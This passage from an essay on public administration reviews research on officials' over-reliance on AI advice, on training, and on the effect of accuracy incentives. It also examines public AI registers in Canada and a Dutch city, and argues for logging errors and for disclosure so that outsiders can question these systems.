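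Neither time pressure nor payment with feedback on each answer removed the pattern. People surrendered more if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on a measure of reasoning ability. Trust is the easiest of these for an employer to change.

Discernment also includes admitting that one does not know. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They picked these questions because their chatbot almost always got them wrong. Everyone was free to decline to answer. In the fourth experiment, some of the 843 participants gained money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones, with a reminder before every question:

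| | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Declined to answer, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Correct, no money at stake | 28% | 11% |
| Correct, money at stake | 27% | 16% |

In another of the experiments, the average confidence rating rose from 29.6 to 75.9 when AI was available and no money was at stake. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as it does in many search engines, and the share of participants who declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

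An official's equivalent of "I don't know" is to ask for another medical report or a colleague's opinion. If a fluent recommendation makes such requests rare, the authority will decide more claims on too little evidence. But answering film trivia is very different from casework, and the participants had no file to check. They may also have reasonably expected that a chatbot would usually know the answer. The experiments do not show how people behave when that expectation is correct.

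These studies measured reliance in the moment rather than a lasting loss of skill. Shaw and Nave cite research on doctors as evidence of the latter. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined bowel examinations that doctors still did without AI at Polish clinics that had introduced it to help find growths. Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations, and afterwards in 22.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison rather than a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. The result is still worrying because these were trained professionals doing a task they performed regularly.

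New officials may be at greater risk because they have not yet learned the skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained. The effect depended on the students' age and on supervision, which suggests working conditions matter. Recruits who train with a tool from their first day may not catch its errors as well as the experienced Allegheny screeners did.

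An authority can protect the skill by making officials use it. Barot compares five ways to arrange a decision and prefers the two in which the official reaches an independent view. In one, the official records a view before seeing the system's output. This works best when the view is not too firm, because people dislike changing their minds. In the other, the official and the system decide separately, and another person settles any disagreement, ideally without knowing which answer came from the system.

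This independence takes a lot of work. If the official and the system disagree on 20 files in 100, the last arrangement requires 120 human decisions for every 100 files, more than officials would make without AI. An authority that bought the system to shorten a queue might use this arrangement only for its most serious decisions and have officials decide perhaps one in ten of the other files unaided. It is still unclear how much practice officials need to maintain their skill.

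### Does training reduce misplaced reliance?

Training seems most promising when it teaches people how a particular system fails. Barot describes a 2022 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues in which participants learned to work with a system that answered questions about short texts. The researchers chose examples in which the system was confident and right, confident and wrong, or unsure. Afterwards, participants were better at deciding when to leave the answer to the system.

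There is less evidence that general courses in AI literacy help. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic cases to 44 doctors who had all taken 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors who received sound advice from a language model scored about 85% on average, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored about 73%. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped, but the training clearly did not fully protect doctors from bad advice. Knowing about AI may even make people overconfident. Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people solve logic problems with ChatGPT, and those who knew more about AI were more confident but worse at judging how well they had done.

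People can become more suspicious of AI advice without becoming more discerning. In one study that Barot reviews, clinicians familiar with machine learning used its recommendations less, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. A better measure of discernment is how much more often people accept right advice than wrong advice.

Suppose officials accept 95% of a tool's right recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones. After a course on the dangers of AI, they accept 80% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones. The gap is still 15 points, so they are warier but no better at telling good advice from bad. If 90 recommendations in 100 are right, they now reject 1.5 more wrong ones per 100, but also 13.5 more right ones. A course that improved discernment might instead lead them to accept 93% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. An authority that counts only how many staff attended,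 or how often they override the tool, cannot tell which course improved discernment.

### Making doubt cheap

Officials who notice something odd may still let it pass if querying it would take too much time or expose them to too much blame. As Barot notes, if an office attributes its decisions to the algorithm, an official who departs from it takes on a responsibility that she could have avoided by agreeing.

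Rewarding accuracy helps somewhat. With money at stake, participants in the fourth experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues consulted the chatbot on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. They still declined to answer far less often than people who had no chatbot. In an earlier experiment, where the researchers mentioned the money only once, it did not significantly change how often people declined. If an office praises careful checking once a year but counts closed files every week, its staff will probably respond to the weekly count.

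Lyu and colleagues found few signs of a discernment culture in British councils. Interviewees described an AI policy that was full of jargon and hard to find, and a lack of formal training. One said that well over 1,000 people at their council used ChatGPT each month. Some blamed secret use partly on official caution, because staff who cannot get an approved tool find their own. Secret use puts personal data at risk. It also makes it hard for staff to ask a colleague whether a chatbot's answer looks right, or to report a mistake it made.

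One interviewee described a social worker who used Microsoft Copilot to summarise an assessment and found, when she read the summary, that it described something completely different. If she had not read it, the person concerned might not have received the right care plan. Her discernment protected only that person. For others to benefit, the council would have to record the error, look for similar ones in other summaries and warn colleagues who use the tool in the same way. Interviewees told Lyu and colleagues that councils rarely discuss error rates, complaints or near misses when they talk about AI. Aviation authorities have long collected confidential reports of near misses, and a benefits agency could do the same as long as it did not punish the people who reported them.

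Logging disagreements would also make it possible to check later whether officials or the tool had been right. But the evidence for these organisational measures comes mostly from interviews and short experiments, not from comparisons of offices with and without them.

### Questions from outside

Colleagues can all overlook the same problem. Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal came to light largely because claimants, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament kept asking questions. Outsiders need to know that a system exists before they can ask good questions about it, and public registers of AI systems are supposed to provide that information.

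Canada's federal AI register lists each system's purpose, users, capabilities, developer and data sources. Das and colleagues found that its 409 systems came from only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies, and that 86% were for use by government employees. Almost a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used. Many did not mention uncertainty, even for tasks such as classifying or summarising documents. One border agency tool draws on 28 banks of personal information to rank possible matches and flag travellers, but its entry barely explains how officers review the flags. A journalist could discover the tool through the register, but would learn little about how reliable its flags are.

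The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, the software that condenses visa applications for Canadian immigration officers. The immigration department maintains that Chinook is an Excel-based tool rather than AI. But an incomplete summary can mislead an officer just as badly whether or not AI produced it, so a register limited to what counts as AI can miss tools that people have good reason to question.

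Canada has published much more about another system, which sorts visitor visa applications by complexity. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) compared the official impact assessment and an outside technical review with about 3,200 Reddit posts on Canadian immigration. On paper the system is well designed. It can find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse one, and they do so without seeing the system's rules or analysis, so its output should not sway them. The department kept a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no tests, although the reviewers had suggested trying more complex models.

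Applicants could learn little from the assessment. Only nine of its 65 risk questions asked for a written explanation. It gave limited detail on which facts the model used or how it defined complexity, and much of the material it mentioned, such as bias tests, was not public. The assessment rated the effect on people's rights as "little to no impact".

On Reddit, applicants tried to work out the criteria from one another's results. One asked about a friend whose refusal letter cited insufficient funds, though the friend had C$1,500 for a four-hour stopover. Others wondered whether holding a US visa would speed up their applications. They also compared waiting times. One user noted that the official estimate had risen from about 210 days to more than 390, and another had heard back after 270. A pregnant woman whose parents had already been refused once did not know whether to apply again before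 the birth. For her, the wait was part of the harm, and the assessment largely overlooked it.

This is a fragile kind of shared discernment. Das and colleagues point out that people with typical cases get useful advice from others like them, but those with unusual cases do not. Applicants who rely on guesswork may also be tempted to present their circumstances misleadingly, which gives officers more to verify and makes the next applicants wait longer. The evidence is thin, since only about 5% of the posts concerned this visa. Much of the confusion also concerned officers' refusals rather than the sorting model. A vague refusal letter would be just as puzzling if no AI had been involved, and publishing the whole decision tree would not have told the traveller how much money was enough.

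People with relevant expertise can get further if the authority cooperates. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch city's register with eight people from the city administration, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society organisations. They focused on Avola, a tool that applies hand-written rules to help caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. In workshops, participants drew the people and institutions around the tool and marked what the register left unexplained. The researchers then used a method from safety engineering to trace how a mistake could get past each safeguard.

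In one of their scenarios, Avola works from out-of-date personal data and recommends a refusal. The caseworker trusts Avola because it "implements the law". The claimant's complaint goes back to the same caseworker, and nobody looks for patterns across complaints. If the ombudsman asks how the city tested the legal rules, the documents do not contain enough information to answer. The researchers did not observe this, but they could not have identified these weaknesses from the register alone, which recorded only that the city had assessed the risks.

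The city let the researchers read one of those assessments. When asked how it measured errors, the city had answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached". It did not track them, so it had no basis for calling them marginal. An outsider found this gap by asking an ordinary question about a system with hand-written rules. De Troya and colleagues note that registers can still be useful to the authority itself, because compiling one forces it to review its systems and their risks. They suggest designing registers for ombudsmen, journalists and campaigners, who are most able to use the information on citizens' behalf.

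### Where discernment runs out

Good judgement does not let officials see how a secret or unreadable model works. In the invented fraud office, officials could be sceptical and still not know that 70 flags in 100 were wrong, because that figure comes from testing many cases. A discerning official can ask for the figure and refuse to treat a flag as evidence until someone supplies it, but managers must be willing to accept that refusal.

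Calls for discernment can also become an easy way to blame staff. Barot warns that the more freedom officials have to depart from a system, the more responsibility they carry for the result. People working with disabled children told Lyu and colleagues of a mismatch between those formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or ability to act. Das and colleagues worry that when Canada's register omits a tool's weaknesses, front-line staff have to discover them for themselves. An authority that is serious about discernment therefore has to fund it, mainly by giving each official fewer cases, so that it doesn't just become another duty for overworked staff.

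Discernment is difficult to measure. When someone can establish the right answer, for instance by planting errors in the system's advice, an authority can compare how often officials accept right and wrong advice. The right answer can rarely be established in asylum cases. There, an authority can check whether officials opened the evidence and gave their own reasons, but not whether they were right to depart from the system.

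One objection is that officials will become less discerning as AI systems improve, and this objection is the most likely to grow with time. Suppose an official checks 20 files a day and spends 15 minutes on each. If the tool is wrong in 30% of them, she meets six errors a day and has good reason to stay alert. If it is wrong in one file in 1,000, she meets one error every 50 working days. Even if she catches every error, each one takes 250 hours of checking to find. No training course will keep most people alert under those conditions, and it may be unreasonable to try.

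The authority would do better to move most of the checking to random audits and appeals, and to keep officials' attention for grave or unusual cases. It cannot stop checking, because rare errors may not be evenly spread. If most of them affect claimants with one uncommon illness, the tool could be useless for that group despite being nearly perfect overall. An official who sees one such claimant a year will not notice the pattern, but a patients' organisation might.

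Even if the authority in the disability case published the model, its test results and its contract with the supplier, the claimant would still lose her benefit unless somebody read page 790 and was willing to act on it. Published information also cannot settle whether an authority should score people for fraud at all, which is the larger question that Leo wants communities to discuss. But without disclosure, even a discerning person has little to work with. A claimant cannot question a summary she has never heard of, and an official cannot allow for an error rate that nobody has measured or told her about. Canada's register already has a field for each system's capabilities. Adding one for its known errors would give officials, applicants and journalists something definite to ask about.
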